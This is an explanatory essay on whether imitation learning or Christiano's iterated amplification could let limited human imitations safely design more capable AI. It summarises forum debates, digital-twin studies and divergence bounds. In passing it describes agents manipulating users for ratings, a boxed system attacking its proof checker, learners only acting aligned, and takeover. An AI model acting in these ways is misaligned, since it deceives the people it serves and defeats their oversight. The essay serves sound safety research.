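# Can limited imitations of humans safely design more capable AI? Iterated amplification and plain imitation compared

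## The question and the two methods it compares

Imitation learning trains an AI system to do what a person would do in the same situation. Iterated amplification, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed, extends this idea. It gives a person many copies of an AI assistant, trains a new assistant to match what that team produces, and then repeats the procedure with the new assistant. Both methods interest people who worry about advanced AI because the system learns from human behaviour, so nobody has to write a formula for what counts as a good result.

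People do AI research, so a system that imitates people well enough could do it too, including designing successors more capable than itself. If so, it is hard to see what iterated amplification is for, since an imitation of a competent researcher could read about the technique and apply it, or pick a better one. Chantiel, a member of the online forum LessWrong, made roughly this argument in 2021. In a later exchange, Vladimir Nesov replied that the imitations anyone could realistically build would be vague, sensible only in familiar situations and for short periods, and far from an upload (a faithful emulation of a particular person's brain). Chantiel had not assumed uploads and thought that a rather limited imitation might be enough. The remaining questions are whether people can trust a partial imitation to design a successor, and whether iterated amplification supplies something that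 the imitation lacks by itself.

### Learning from what people do

An imitation learner starts from a record of an expert at work. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the task as approximating the expert's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every state, typically from pairs of a state s and an action a supplied by the expert. The state might be a half-finished program and a bug report, and the action the next line of code the programmer typed.

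The simplest version is called behaviour cloning. A neural network takes the state as input and assigns a probability to every possible response, and training adjusts the network to make the responses people actually gave as probable as possible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and similar machines, gives the objective as the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions. In its simplest form, this is the sum −Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) over all the examples, where π is the network's policy. The sum depends only on how probable the network made each person's response, not on how good the response was. An example adds 0.69 to the sum if the network gave the person's response a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the probability was 0.9.

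In reinforcement learning, the system instead tries things out, a reward signal scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains that the human expert evaluates the system's behaviour in reinforcement learning and provides a demonstration in imitation learning. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) also distinguishes trial and error on a reward from mimicry of an expert. A system that learns by trial and error can find strategies that no person has thought of, but it will also find unwanted ways to score well. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of an agent rewarded according to the satisfaction that users report, which may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

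Imitation largely avoids that trap, but it limits how capable the system can become. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that the learner is generally not designed to outperform the expert, although they list methods that try. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, starts from the same trade-off. She writes that keeping a system within the range of known human behaviour reduces but does not eliminate the risk that it pursues the wrong thing, and severely limits what it can do. Even so, an imitator can run much faster than the person it copies, and many copies of it can run at once. Iterated amplification tries to use these two advantages to produce better answers.

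### Amplification and distillation

Some tasks are too large for one person to do well or even to judge. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. A person could ask one copy of an assistant to estimate what each design would cost, another to find which groups of passengers each would serve badly, and a third to search for risks. The person then decides how to weigh the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts. In amplification, a human H receives a question, puts sub-questions one after another to copies of the current assistant, and composes an answer from their replies. This process is slow and resource-intensive, but it only has to produce somewhat better answers than the assistant working alone. The method assumes that a person can coordinate several copies well enough to achieve that, though whether people can split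 hard problems in this way is open to doubt.

Distillation then makes the result cheap. Training shows a new model the original questions and the team's final answers, leaves out the sub-questions, and teaches the model to give in one step what the team reached in many. In other branches of machine learning "distillation" has a narrower sense, in which one network learns the full spread of another network's probabilities. The step in Christiano's scheme is closer to ordinary imitation, with a team in the place of the expert. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) accordingly describes the imitative form of the method as training a model M, again and again, to imitate Amp(M), a human who answers questions with access to M. (One can also let the team hand out rewards for the new assistant to maximise, which brings back reinforcement learning and its hazards.)

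A round consists of one amplification and one distillation. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, an essay critical of the scheme, writes the recursion like this:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

A[n] is the assistant after n rounds. The human H takes part in every round, but only the assistant changes. If A[0] has learned from H alone, plain imitation is the case in which training stops at A[0].

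*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* assumes for its main example that the first assistant, A[0], already does a personal assistant's job almost as well as a human. The experiments of Christiano and colleagues instead started with a model that answered at random. At that stage the assistant's replies are useless, and the human can answer only the questions that need no help. The model learns to copy those easy answers, which lets the human answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones. The model then learns those answers in turn. This matters for limited imitators because the scheme does not require a good copy of a person at the outset, though it does require someone or something that can split questions and combine answers sensibly in every round.

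The working system most similar to iterated amplification is AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go without any record of human games. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search procedure consults the network repeatedly while looking ahead to find better moves than the network would pick alone. Training then teaches the network to predict the search's choices, so the next search starts from a better network. In the terms of *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the search amplifies the network and the network distils the search. But the rules of Go determine who has won, while no such rule exists for a good transit system. The only standard available is implicit in how the human divides the question and combines the answers. The scheme therefore still needs the human, although a model of the human's part may take over much of the work.

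If every distillation were perfect, A[0] would answer as H does, A[1] would answer as H would with assistants who answer as H does, and each later agent would add another layer of assistants. Christiano calls the limit of this series HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It is a person who can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. This amounts to an endless tree of people who pass sub-questions down and answers up. Nobody could build it, but it defines what the training is aiming at, and Christiano offered it as the most precise account he had of a person's enlightened judgement. If all goes well, training can produce an agent that "approximates" (the quotation marks are in the original) an exponentially large team of copies of H. Christiano and colleagues add that the way the agent reaches its answers will generally not resemble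 the tree.

### What a round saves

The argument for distillation is that it saves human work. Suppose a person splits a question into five sub-questions, a different person splits each of those into five more, and so on through four levels of splitting. A single answer then takes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781 short pieces of human work. With distilled assistants, the same tree grows by one layer per round.

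| Who answers | Pieces of human work the answer stands in for |
|---|---|
| A[0], which imitates H alone | 1 |
| A[1], which imitates H with five calls to A[0] | 6 |
| A[2], which imitates H with five calls to A[1] | 31 |
| A[3], which imitates H with five calls to A[2] | 156 |
| H with five calls to A[3] | 781 |

In the last row, one person does one short piece of work and calls an assistant five times. No one ever assembles the whole tree. A fifth level of splitting would bring the full tree to 3,906 pieces, but the team using a distilled assistant would still be one person making five calls.

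Training the assistants also takes human work. If each of the four assistants had to learn from 10,000 worked examples, each requiring one piece of human work, training would take 40,000 pieces before the first real question arrived, and the method would reduce total human work only from about the fifty-second question onwards. Christiano and colleagues reduced the work required from the human by training a second model to predict how the human would split questions and combine answers, then using that model to generate most of the training data. On their five toy problems, which included finding the shortest path through a network of points, the method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of splitting and combining, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. A hand-coded algorithm played the human in these experiments, so the results give little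 indication of what would be required with real people and real questions.

All of the saving depends on each answer from A[3] being as good as the answer that the 156 people in its part of the tree would have given. If A[3] has learned only the style of such answers, the person at the top combines five plausible mistakes, and the result lacks the work of the other 780 people. Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) argue in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that a tree of calls that grows exponentially with the size of the problem cannot in general be distilled into a single call, whatever the model. They use multiplication as an example. A person can break 384 × 19 into simpler products until only the times tables remain, but a small neural network cannot learn to multiply large integers in one step, even from correct answers. They contrast this with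 AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, whose network condenses a game tree far too large to search and plays impressively by human standards, though not perfectly. How much of a tree's work can be distilled therefore depends on the particular task and model, and no general argument settles how much can be distilled when the task is designing an AI system.

### Ability, safety and the safety of what comes next

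The imitator's capability, its safety, and the safety of what it builds are separate questions that are easy to confuse. An imitator that writes a researcher's emails convincingly but can't keep track of a month-long project cannot design much of a successor, even if it is harmless. A very capable imitator may still be unsafe if, in a situation its training examples didn't cover, it does something the researcher would have refused to do. An imitator that is both capable and safe can still build something dangerous by mistake, because a faithful imitation of well-meaning researchers can make the same kinds of mistakes they do.

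*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* explains why a system's good behavior does not guarantee good behavior in the successor it builds. A spam filter, for example, is safe as long as it has no influence over who sends or receives messages, but it may not be safe once it has that influence. Suppose that A[n] behaves well on a set of tasks T[n], with a set of possible policies P[n]. Careful training may well produce an A[n+1] that behaves equally well on the same tasks with the same policies. But A[n+1] is built to do harder tasks, T[n+1], with a larger set of policies, P[n+1], and its good behavior on T[n] with P[n] does not show how it will behave in this new setting. The same problem arises when an imitator designs its successor by any other method.

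## Perfect uploads and limited imitators

The severity of this problem depends on how much of a person the imitator copies. An upload would copy everything that matters, so it would examine a successor's design with the original person's knowledge and scruples. Nobody can make an upload today, and every imitator people can make leaves something out.

### What a limited imitator leaves out

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised a version of Christiano's scheme in which each copy of a person works for only one day. The copies don't work longer because that would require month-long training examples, and nobody could collect enough of those. A one-day copy can attempt anything the person might attempt in a day, but what it learns disappears when the day ends. Making the copies more accurate would not remove this limit. Nesov pointed out that even exact uploads would face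 it if someone ran them for an hour or a day and then erased what they had learned.

Chantiel imagined a text-only imitator that learns from top researchers' papers and then writes new ones far faster than they do. It could cover every subject that researchers publish on, but it would have a different gap, because papers rarely record abandoned experiments or the conversation that made someone drop a bad idea. A predictor of one kind of judgement is much narrower, and might estimate only whether readers will find an explanation confusing.

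Chantiel's minimal case requires even less imitation. Chantiel wrote that an AI that designs improvements to itself might need to know only a few things, such as "make this algorithm score better on this thing without taking over the world". A program can measure whether the algorithm scores better. The condition about not taking over the world is short, but it applies to every plan the system could consider, and Chantiel accepted that it would be a problem if the system were unreliable on this condition.

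| Imitator | Breadth | Duration | Learning | Unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Everything the person can do | No fixed limit | Learns as the person would | Reacts as the person would, well or badly |
| One-day copy | Anything in a day's work | One day | Learns during the day, then loses it | Uncertain wherever its examples give no guide |
| Text-only imitator | Any subject people write about | The length of text it can take in | Uses what is in that text, keeps nothing afterwards | Writes something plausible, which the person might not have written |
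| Predictor of one judgement | One kind of question | One answer | None until someone retrains it | Still answers, perhaps with no sign that it is guessing |
| Chantiel's minimal case | One design task and one prohibition | As long as the task | Only what the task requires | Depends on how well it has learned the prohibition |

Most of the difficulties raised in an exchange between Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who favours imitation as a route to safety, and Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI and philosophy, concerned learning and unfamiliar situations. Cohen proposed imitating households of people who take turns at a computer. An upload would remember its childhood, but Dai asked what such an imitator would say about its own if nobody in the training examples had talked about theirs. Cohen answered that a good enough imitation would have childhood memories, although it had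 never had a childhood, and that a weaker one would stop behaving like a person at that point. He did not know what computation would produce the memories. Dai also wondered whether the imitator would stick to memories it had made up, and whether it might panic on realising that they were false.

Cohen had also suggested that his imitator could learn new skills from a textbook. Dai objected that an imitator running much faster than its human trainers would read more than they could, so training would favour versions that behaved as if they had not read the extra material. Cohen withdrew the suggestion, though he thought the imitator could still do its other tasks competently. This limit on learning is a serious gap in a system meant to design AI, because researchers constantly build on recent findings.

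### Why an upload would be safe

Yudkowsky rejects most of Christiano's scheme but grants that exact imitation would work. Here, an AI system is aligned with a person if it pursues what that person wants. An exact imitation of someone would be as well aligned as the original, so it would deserve the same trust. Yudkowsky named Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman as people he considers reasonably aligned, and said he could accept giving them "the keys to the universe" because he would expect them to hand the keys back later.

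Cole Wyeth, an AI safety researcher, built a more general argument on this idea. Suppose that someone scans a brain and runs the emulation faster than the original. The emulation is the more capable of the two, but it may still want what the original wants. So near-perfect alignment between a weaker agent and a stronger one is possible, at least for some agents. Wyeth calls this an existence proof, and he suspects that it is essentially the only example. He separates these ideas into four claims:

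- Weak upload sufficiency: a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original.
- Strong upload sufficiency: near-perfect alignment between original and emulation is possible. It can even centre on the original, so that the emulation acts for the desires the original had before the upload.
- Weak upload necessity: for a typical agent, it is in practice very difficult to make a smarter agent aligned to her without building it, implicitly or explicitly, around an emulation of her.
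- Strong upload necessity: a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation is impossible to construct.

Wyeth is confident that weak sufficiency holds, though he concedes that it could fail, for instance if someone ran an emulation 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. He thinks strong sufficiency holds approximately for some people and not for others. Torture could turn almost any emulation against its original, and being forced to work constantly for no reward might do the same. Even a contented emulation would drift from its original over the years unless it kept studying her. He considers strong necessity a very strong claim but gives it a decent chance of holding for nearly all humans.

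The necessity claims matter more than the sufficiency claims for limited imitators. If weak necessity is true, a limited imitator will find it very hard to design an aligned successor unless that successor acquires the full model of a person that the imitator lacks. Wyeth illustrates this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI works out a person's goals by observing and interacting with her. He predicts that if such a system succeeds, its model of the person will have become detailed enough to amount to an emulation.

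He also considers several possible counterexamples. Committed altruists may share goals without being copies of one another. Wyeth accepts them as a potential counterexample, though he suspects each would build a slightly different ideal world. Parents care about their children, but in his view they achieve alignment largely by imposing values on them. He thinks friendship supports his position, because close friends carry detailed models of each other. The last case is a superintelligent system that people lock in a box and use only to prove theorems, which a separate program checks. Such a system could serve its user without containing any model of her. Wyeth concedes this counterexample but doubts it matters much in practice, since the system could mislead people through the pattern of proofs it fails to deliver, or could attack the checking program.

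The claims that an upload is necessary concern a high standard of alignment, and Chantiel asked for less. A successor that shares people's values only roughly might be good enough for a long time if they can correct it and it does not seize control. Wyeth himself gives this kind of corrigibility a role, saying that a program still learning to be someone's emulation should know that it is unfinished and want the person to complete it. If a limited imitator could reliably produce successors with that disposition, it would not need to settle whether perfect alignment requires an upload.

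### Metaethics, power and strange conditions

Wei Dai objected that strong upload necessity depends on a position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether anything makes them true. On one view, no facts settle what everyone should value, but there are facts about the right way to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into definite preferences. Researchers could then, in principle, discover those facts and build an aligned system without emulating anyone. An emulation might even be the wrong tool, because the person it copies may lack the ability or inclination to make the necessary philosophical progress. On a rival view, there are no facts of either kind, and each person can only reflect until they make up their mind, in a way that depends on their own psychology. Finding out what a person values would then require running their mind, so emulation would be the only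 way forward.

Wyeth thinks the rival view is basically right. He holds that a person's values may be about as complex as their mind, so evaluating them more or less requires running the mind. Dai asked whether a safety plan should rest on any such assumption, given that philosophers disagree widely and are unlikely to agree in time. Wyeth replied that his plan does not depend on it, because only some uploads would need to work out their values, and they could do so after the immediate danger from AI had passed.

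Dai's worry about power does not depend on metaethics. He fears that uploads who control whole stars or galaxies might do terrible things with them or waste them. Wyeth proposed choosing the first people to upload for their philosophical competence. Dai answered that many people would oppose this because the candidates would not be representative. For example, he expects far more atheists among them than in the general population. He also asked why the first uploads, once in power, would upload anyone else.

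Dai also worried about the imitators in Cohen's plan that would manage other imitators. He pointed out that they would probably suspect that they were imitations too, a situation far from anything in their training examples, and that some might panic or develop ambitions to reshape the world. Cohen considered these risks minor compared with the usual dangers of advanced AI. He thought the right test was whether well-adjusted humans would behave that way if someone called them in to choose the next action. That is the right test for an upload, which would do what the person would do and so is only as safe as that person would be with enormous power and an odd existence. A limited imitator is in a worse position because it has no examples of people in those circumstances to learn from.

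### Why exact imitation would come late

Nesov accepted that uploads could take over most of the work, since they could come up with any design for a safe AI at least as well as anyone else. But he objected that nobody has uploads, and that most plans for getting them before general AI arrives would require advanced AI techniques. Someone could use the same techniques to build an AI that pursues its own goals, which is the danger the uploads were supposed to remove. He therefore expected that people would have to make do with vague, short-lived imitations.

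Yudkowsky argued that exact imitation is harder than superior performance, using the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku as an example. Building a program that beats Shusaku is easier than building one whose play a scholar of his games couldn't distinguish from his, because the imitator has to reproduce his taste and mistakes instead of just finding good moves. He added that people are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate them without pencil and paper. A machine that could pass for a human under any test would need all the human's abilities in addition to its own, so he expected it to be smarter than any person on Earth.

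There may therefore be a dangerous delay between the first AI that could cause a catastrophe and the first AI that could imitate a person exactly. The system that learns the exact imitation would also be extremely powerful, so its builders would have to control a dangerous AI before they had the trustworthy copy that was meant to help them. Yudkowsky also suspects that such a learner might only be acting the part while having aims of its own. Christiano replied that he totally agreed that perfect imitation is difficult, but that his scheme did not depend on it.

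Dai and Cohen disagreed about the size of this delay. Dai argued that an AI pursuing a goal can model people as coarsely as the goal allows, whereas an imitator has to reproduce them in detail whatever its task. He added that the imitator needs training data about people in particular, which costs more to collect. Cohen thought the two tasks were about equally hard. He argued that an AI trying to take over the world would have to predict clever people's attempts to stop it and model much of the rest of the world too, while an imitator needs to predict only a few people in the situations they face. Neither had measurements to support his estimate. They were discussing imitators accurate enough to be trusted, but the ones people have been building and testing are much rougher.

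### How faithful present imitators are

The broadest test of imitation in psychology experiments comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They created a model called Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur takes the instructions and a participant's choices so far and gives a probability for each possible next choice. They trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average negative log-likelihood, the quantity that behaviour cloning minimises, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised models from psychology. A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 0.64 to the choice the person made, while Llama gave about 0.56.

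Centaur kept its advantage when the cover story of an experiment changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a gambling task offered three options instead of two. On logic questions, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of its training, it gave the person's actual answer a typical probability of about 0.19, compared with 0.15 for Llama (scores of 1.65 and 1.92). Scores from tasks with different numbers of possible answers are not directly comparable, but Centaur still gave most of the probability to answers that the person did not choose. The training data contained little about how individuals differ, came mostly from Western, educated populations, and excluded any experiment that could not be turned into text. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also raises theoretical concerns about treating Centaur's predictive success as evidence that it shares the mechanisms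 of human thought. An upload would share those mechanisms by construction, which is the main reason to expect it to behave like the person in untested situations.

Other researchers have tried to imitate particular people. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer as that person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) repeats the figure that drew attention to the first version of this work: the simulations matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and gives the raw figures. The last column of the table shows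 each figure divided by people's own consistency.

| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person | As a share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
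| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A share of 92% is less close to a copy than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75%. The best simulation closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency, which is still a substantial gain. Park and colleagues checked that the gain did not come only from repeated questions by removing survey items that substantially overlapped with the interview. However, the interviews still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining items and gave some basis for inferring it in about four in ten.

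The gain disappeared when people made choices with real money at stake. In five economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the simulations built from interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29 in predicting a person's choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the group's average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The simulations leaned towards whatever would earn the most money, and no amount of background about the person corrected this. What people said about their lives did not help the model predict how they would act under new incentives, which is closer to what one would want to know about an AI designer.

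Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested imitation on new material more systematically. They gave 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes to people who had already answered more than 500 questions for the *Twin-2K-500* dataset. They then gave the same studies to each person's digital twin, a language model that answers as that person on the basis of those earlier answers. The twins' accuracy, measured as one minus the average error on each question's scale, was 0.748. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, one given only demographics scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation across people between the twins' answers and the humans' averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

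Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out what such twins are missing. They split each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular view of this question + noise

Noise is the part of an answer that changes when the same person answers again. In the *Twin-2K-500* data, where people answered some questions twice, noise made up 38.8% of the variation around the average answers, general tendencies 6.4%, and particular views 54.8%. The language model recovered about a tenth of the particular views, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than using the language model. Training the model further on human answers made its answers vary more like a real population's in one dataset,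 but made it worse at predicting which person would give which answer in both datasets where they could test this. A model can therefore reproduce the variation in a population without reproducing the answers of particular people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that a low average error is not in itself evidence of individualised behaviour.

The newer results of Park and colleagues are better than this suggests. With interviews and surveys together, their simulations agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation only 64% of the time, whereas the twins of Peng and colleagues were closer to a generic model than to their originals. The newer model and the interviews may both have helped, but the questions also differed. The General Social Survey asks about the kind of attitudes that people describe in interviews, while the 19 studies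 introduced new situations. Fidelity therefore seems to depend heavily on how close the test is to the information the model already has about the person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) accordingly treats whether twins can stand in for people as a question to test separately for each use, not as a general property of a model.

None of this research measured how long an imitation stays accurate. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the interview-based simulations reproduced recorded answers and were not tested in live conversation, with judges who knew the person well, or over long periods. An imitator that designs AI systems would have to keep resembling the person through weeks of connected decisions.

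It would not necessarily have to resemble a particular person, though. A system that judged designs as a typical careful researcher would might be useful even if it captured nothing distinctive about any individual. It would still need to behave like a typical person when the problem is new, and one comparison in the 19 studies bears on this. People tend to stay with whatever option is preselected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed the effect strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one, where their choices differed from those of the people they were imitating. Peng and colleagues think the likely reason is that the model's training data included the classic experiment and its result, while the new experiment had no published result to draw on.

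## What is lost when the imitation is inexact

Yudkowsky did not know how fast the safety of an exact imitation disappears as the imitation gets worse. Christiano's scheme used inexact copies, so Yudkowsky thought a great deal depended on how much of that safety they keep.

He wrote D for the degree of imperfection that a scheme tolerates. A D-imitation is a copy of a person that is off by no more than D. If someone assembles D-imitations into a team and trains a new system to copy the team, again to within D, the result is a DD-imitation. Yudkowsky said he would start to take a practical interest in Christiano's scheme if he believed all of the following:

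- People can build AI systems able to learn D-imitations and DD-imitations before some other AI ends the world.
- Both kinds of imitation reliably keep the goodness of the people they copy.
- A team of D-imitations is clever enough to perform a pivotal act (one large enough to remove the danger from other AI projects), the good intentions of its members govern what the team does, and a DD-imitation of the team keeps this property.
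- People can either trust one AI of that power to imitate faithfully, or extract faithful imitations from many AIs they do not trust, with few human examples and a slowdown nearer to twentyfold than a millionfold.

He added that if people could trust one powerful AI to imitate faithfully, they could presumably use whatever made it trustworthy to align a powerful AI directly. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought that even a tenfold one would almost certainly make the plan fail. For a limited imitator, though, the condition about goodness matters most, and whether it holds depends on what D measures.

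### Three ways of being slightly wrong

D might be a numerical distance between the imitator's output and the person's. In that case, Yudkowsky expected the safety guarantee to disappear very quickly if anything intelligent was choosing the errors. Changing one character of a 10,000-character program can turn a check that keeps intruders out into one that lets them in, even though the program is still 99.99% identical to the one the person would have written.

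He was much more comfortable with an imitator that behaves exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower. A slightly less intelligent Christiano would not hide malicious code in a program for solving a Rubik's Cube. But the lower IQ must be the only difference, and people must know that it is. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it lowers an overall error score without controlling which errors remain. The simulated people that Park and colleagues tested in economic games erred by favouring whatever paid most, and a tendency like that changes a person's motives rather than their intelligence.

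Lastly, D might mean that a human judge cannot tell the imitator from a person. Yudkowsky thought this standard gave no guarantee against harms that a human judge cannot detect, and he believed that many lethal harms are of that kind.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, use a similar-sounding standard to reach a hopeful conclusion. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did so would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a person, whereas an advanced imitator will probably imitate well. The argument is a good one for open takeover, which is very far from ordinary human behaviour. It is less reassuring about a flaw in the design of a successor, because human engineers often produce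 flawed designs and an imitator that did the same would not stand out as inhuman.

### How much harm a small divergence permits

The usual measure of distance in imitation learning is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For one decision it is

KL(human || imitator) = Σ h(a) log [h(a) / m(a)]

where h(a) is the probability that the human takes action a, m(a) is the imitator's probability for the same action, and the sum runs over all the actions available. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Behaviour cloning pushes this quantity down, since its average score equals the human's own unpredictability plus the KL.

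Suppose the human would never take some act, but the imitator takes it with probability q. The imitator then has a total probability of only 1 − q for everything the human might do, so on average it assigns too little probability to the human's actual choices, by at least a factor of 1 − q. The divergence is therefore at least −log(1 − q). It follows that if the divergence is e nats per decision, q is at most 1 − exp(−e). Divergences add up over a run of decisions, so the chance that the imitator takes at least one such act in n decisions is at most 1 − exp(−ne).

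| Divergence per decision (nats) | Highest possible chance in one decision | Highest possible chance in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0% | over 99.9999% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 1.0% |

An imitator with a divergence of 0.02 nats per decision looks very good on any single decision, but over 1,000 decisions the bound guarantees nothing. Keeping the total risk below 1% requires a divergence about 2,000 times smaller. The divergence must also be this small in the situations where people use the imitator, and a low average on familiar training examples does not establish that.

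These figures limit what can happen but do not predict what will. An imitator could differ from a person by 0.02 nats if it copied them perfectly 98% of the time and did something monstrous the other 2%. It could differ by almost the same amount if it opened 60% of its emails with "Hello" when the person chooses evenly between "Hello" and "Hi". The figure alone therefore cannot be used to tell which kind of error the imitator makes.

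Current imitators are probably far from the bottom row. The psychology model Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama model by an average of 0.14 nats, so Llama's divergence from those people was at least 0.14 nats per choice, seven times the figure in the top row. Centaur's own divergence is harder to establish because its score also includes the people's own unpredictability.

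Checking for a very small divergence also takes a lot of human work. Yudkowsky considered a predictor that reserves 0.0001% of its probability for messages that no human would send. Each genuine human message lowers the odds on that predictor by about one part in a million, so it takes around a million messages to shift the odds by a factor of 2.7 and around seven million to reach 1,000 to 1. Each sample in his example was a person thinking for a day, so seven million samples would take about 19,000 years of human work. Christiano guessed that a better test could need only a fixed number of samples for each bad predictor. He called this a tricky mathematical problem and expected people could solve it.

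An imitator could instead ask for help when it is unsure. In the plan that Cohen defended against Wei Dai, the system keeps many hypotheses about how the humans choose, and a human makes the next decision if the system expects to learn more than a threshold amount from seeing it. Otherwise the system imitates, and its divergence from the human is less than the threshold divided by the probability it assigns to the true hypothesis. If that probability is 10%, a threshold of 0.000001 nats keeps the divergence below the 0.00001 required in the table.

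*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a guarantee that allows for the fact that a single mistake during learning can change everything that happens afterwards. If an event would have been unlikely with the human acting the whole time, the guarantee puts an upper limit on its likelihood with the imitator acting, even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing. The imitator's requests for help also quickly become rare. In Cohen's earlier version, the guarantee fails if the true hypothesis is missing from the list of hypotheses the imitator considers. That list was every computer program of a certain form, which no real machine could search. A neural network too small to represent how a person thinks cannot include the true hypothesis.

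The difference between a person and a model of a person becomes more serious when something optimises against the model. Developers often train a language model to predict human text, then improve it with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the predictive model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty stops reliably controlling an advanced system when it is measured against a Bayesian prediction of a trusted policy instead of the policy itself. The size of the penalty partly explains why. For an act the person would never take, a penalty measured against the person would be infinite. If the imitator gives the act a probability of 2%, the penalty for taking it with certainty is log(1/0.02), or 3.9 nats. If the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001%, the penalty is 11.5 nats. Making the probability 2,000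 times smaller only about triples the penalty, and a large enough reward would still outweigh it.

Without such pressure, the errors might well be mild. Cohen told Dai that moderate inaccuracy about human values is not particularly dangerous in an imitator. He argued that complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error in a model of a person, and that an imitator would copy people's tendency to pursue their goals lazily and with common sense. He also expected the remaining errors to concern quirks and biases more than what matters to the task, since the task shapes most of what the person does. Dai worried that an imitator might spend much of its capacity on those quirks. The experiments on digital twins do not settle this, because they measured how often the imitation was wrong, not how harmful a wrong answer would be.

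### Copying only the failures

All of this assumes that training produces the closest imitation available and that the closest imitation is the one people want. Christiano's *Against mimicry* gives a counterexample in which a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can knock them over almost exactly as the person does, so its closest imitation of the person is to knock them over.

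People would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But the person never stacks slowly, so a slow success doesn't match the person's behavior at all, while a collapse almost perfectly matches something the person sometimes does. The table compares a robot that always fails with one that stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails otherwise.

| What the training measures | Always fails | Stacks slowly, fails 5% | Better score |
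|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and human do the same thing | 5% | 0.25% | Always fails |
| KL(robot \|\| human), lower is better | 3.0 nats | Infinite | Always fails |
| Accuracy of a judge guessing who made one attempt, lower is better | 97.5% | 97.5% | Neither |
| Average gap from the human, with a failure counting 1 and each second's delay 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.33 | Stacks slowly |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 0% | 95% | Stacks slowly |

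Christiano wrote that making the robot hard to distinguish from the human also favours a robot that always fails. This is true if the judge reports its confidence and training penalises the robot based on that confidence. If the judge only names the more likely source, it does equally well against both robots.

The measure that counts delay gives a sensible result only because someone chose to weight a second much less than a collapsed pile. If each second had a weight above about 0.14, constant failure would score best again. Choosing that weight means telling the system what the task is for, and imitation was attractive partly because nobody would have to do that. Christiano concluded that the sensible response, and the only one people then understood, was to go back to maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. Maximising such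 a score brings back the risks of optimising against a judge.

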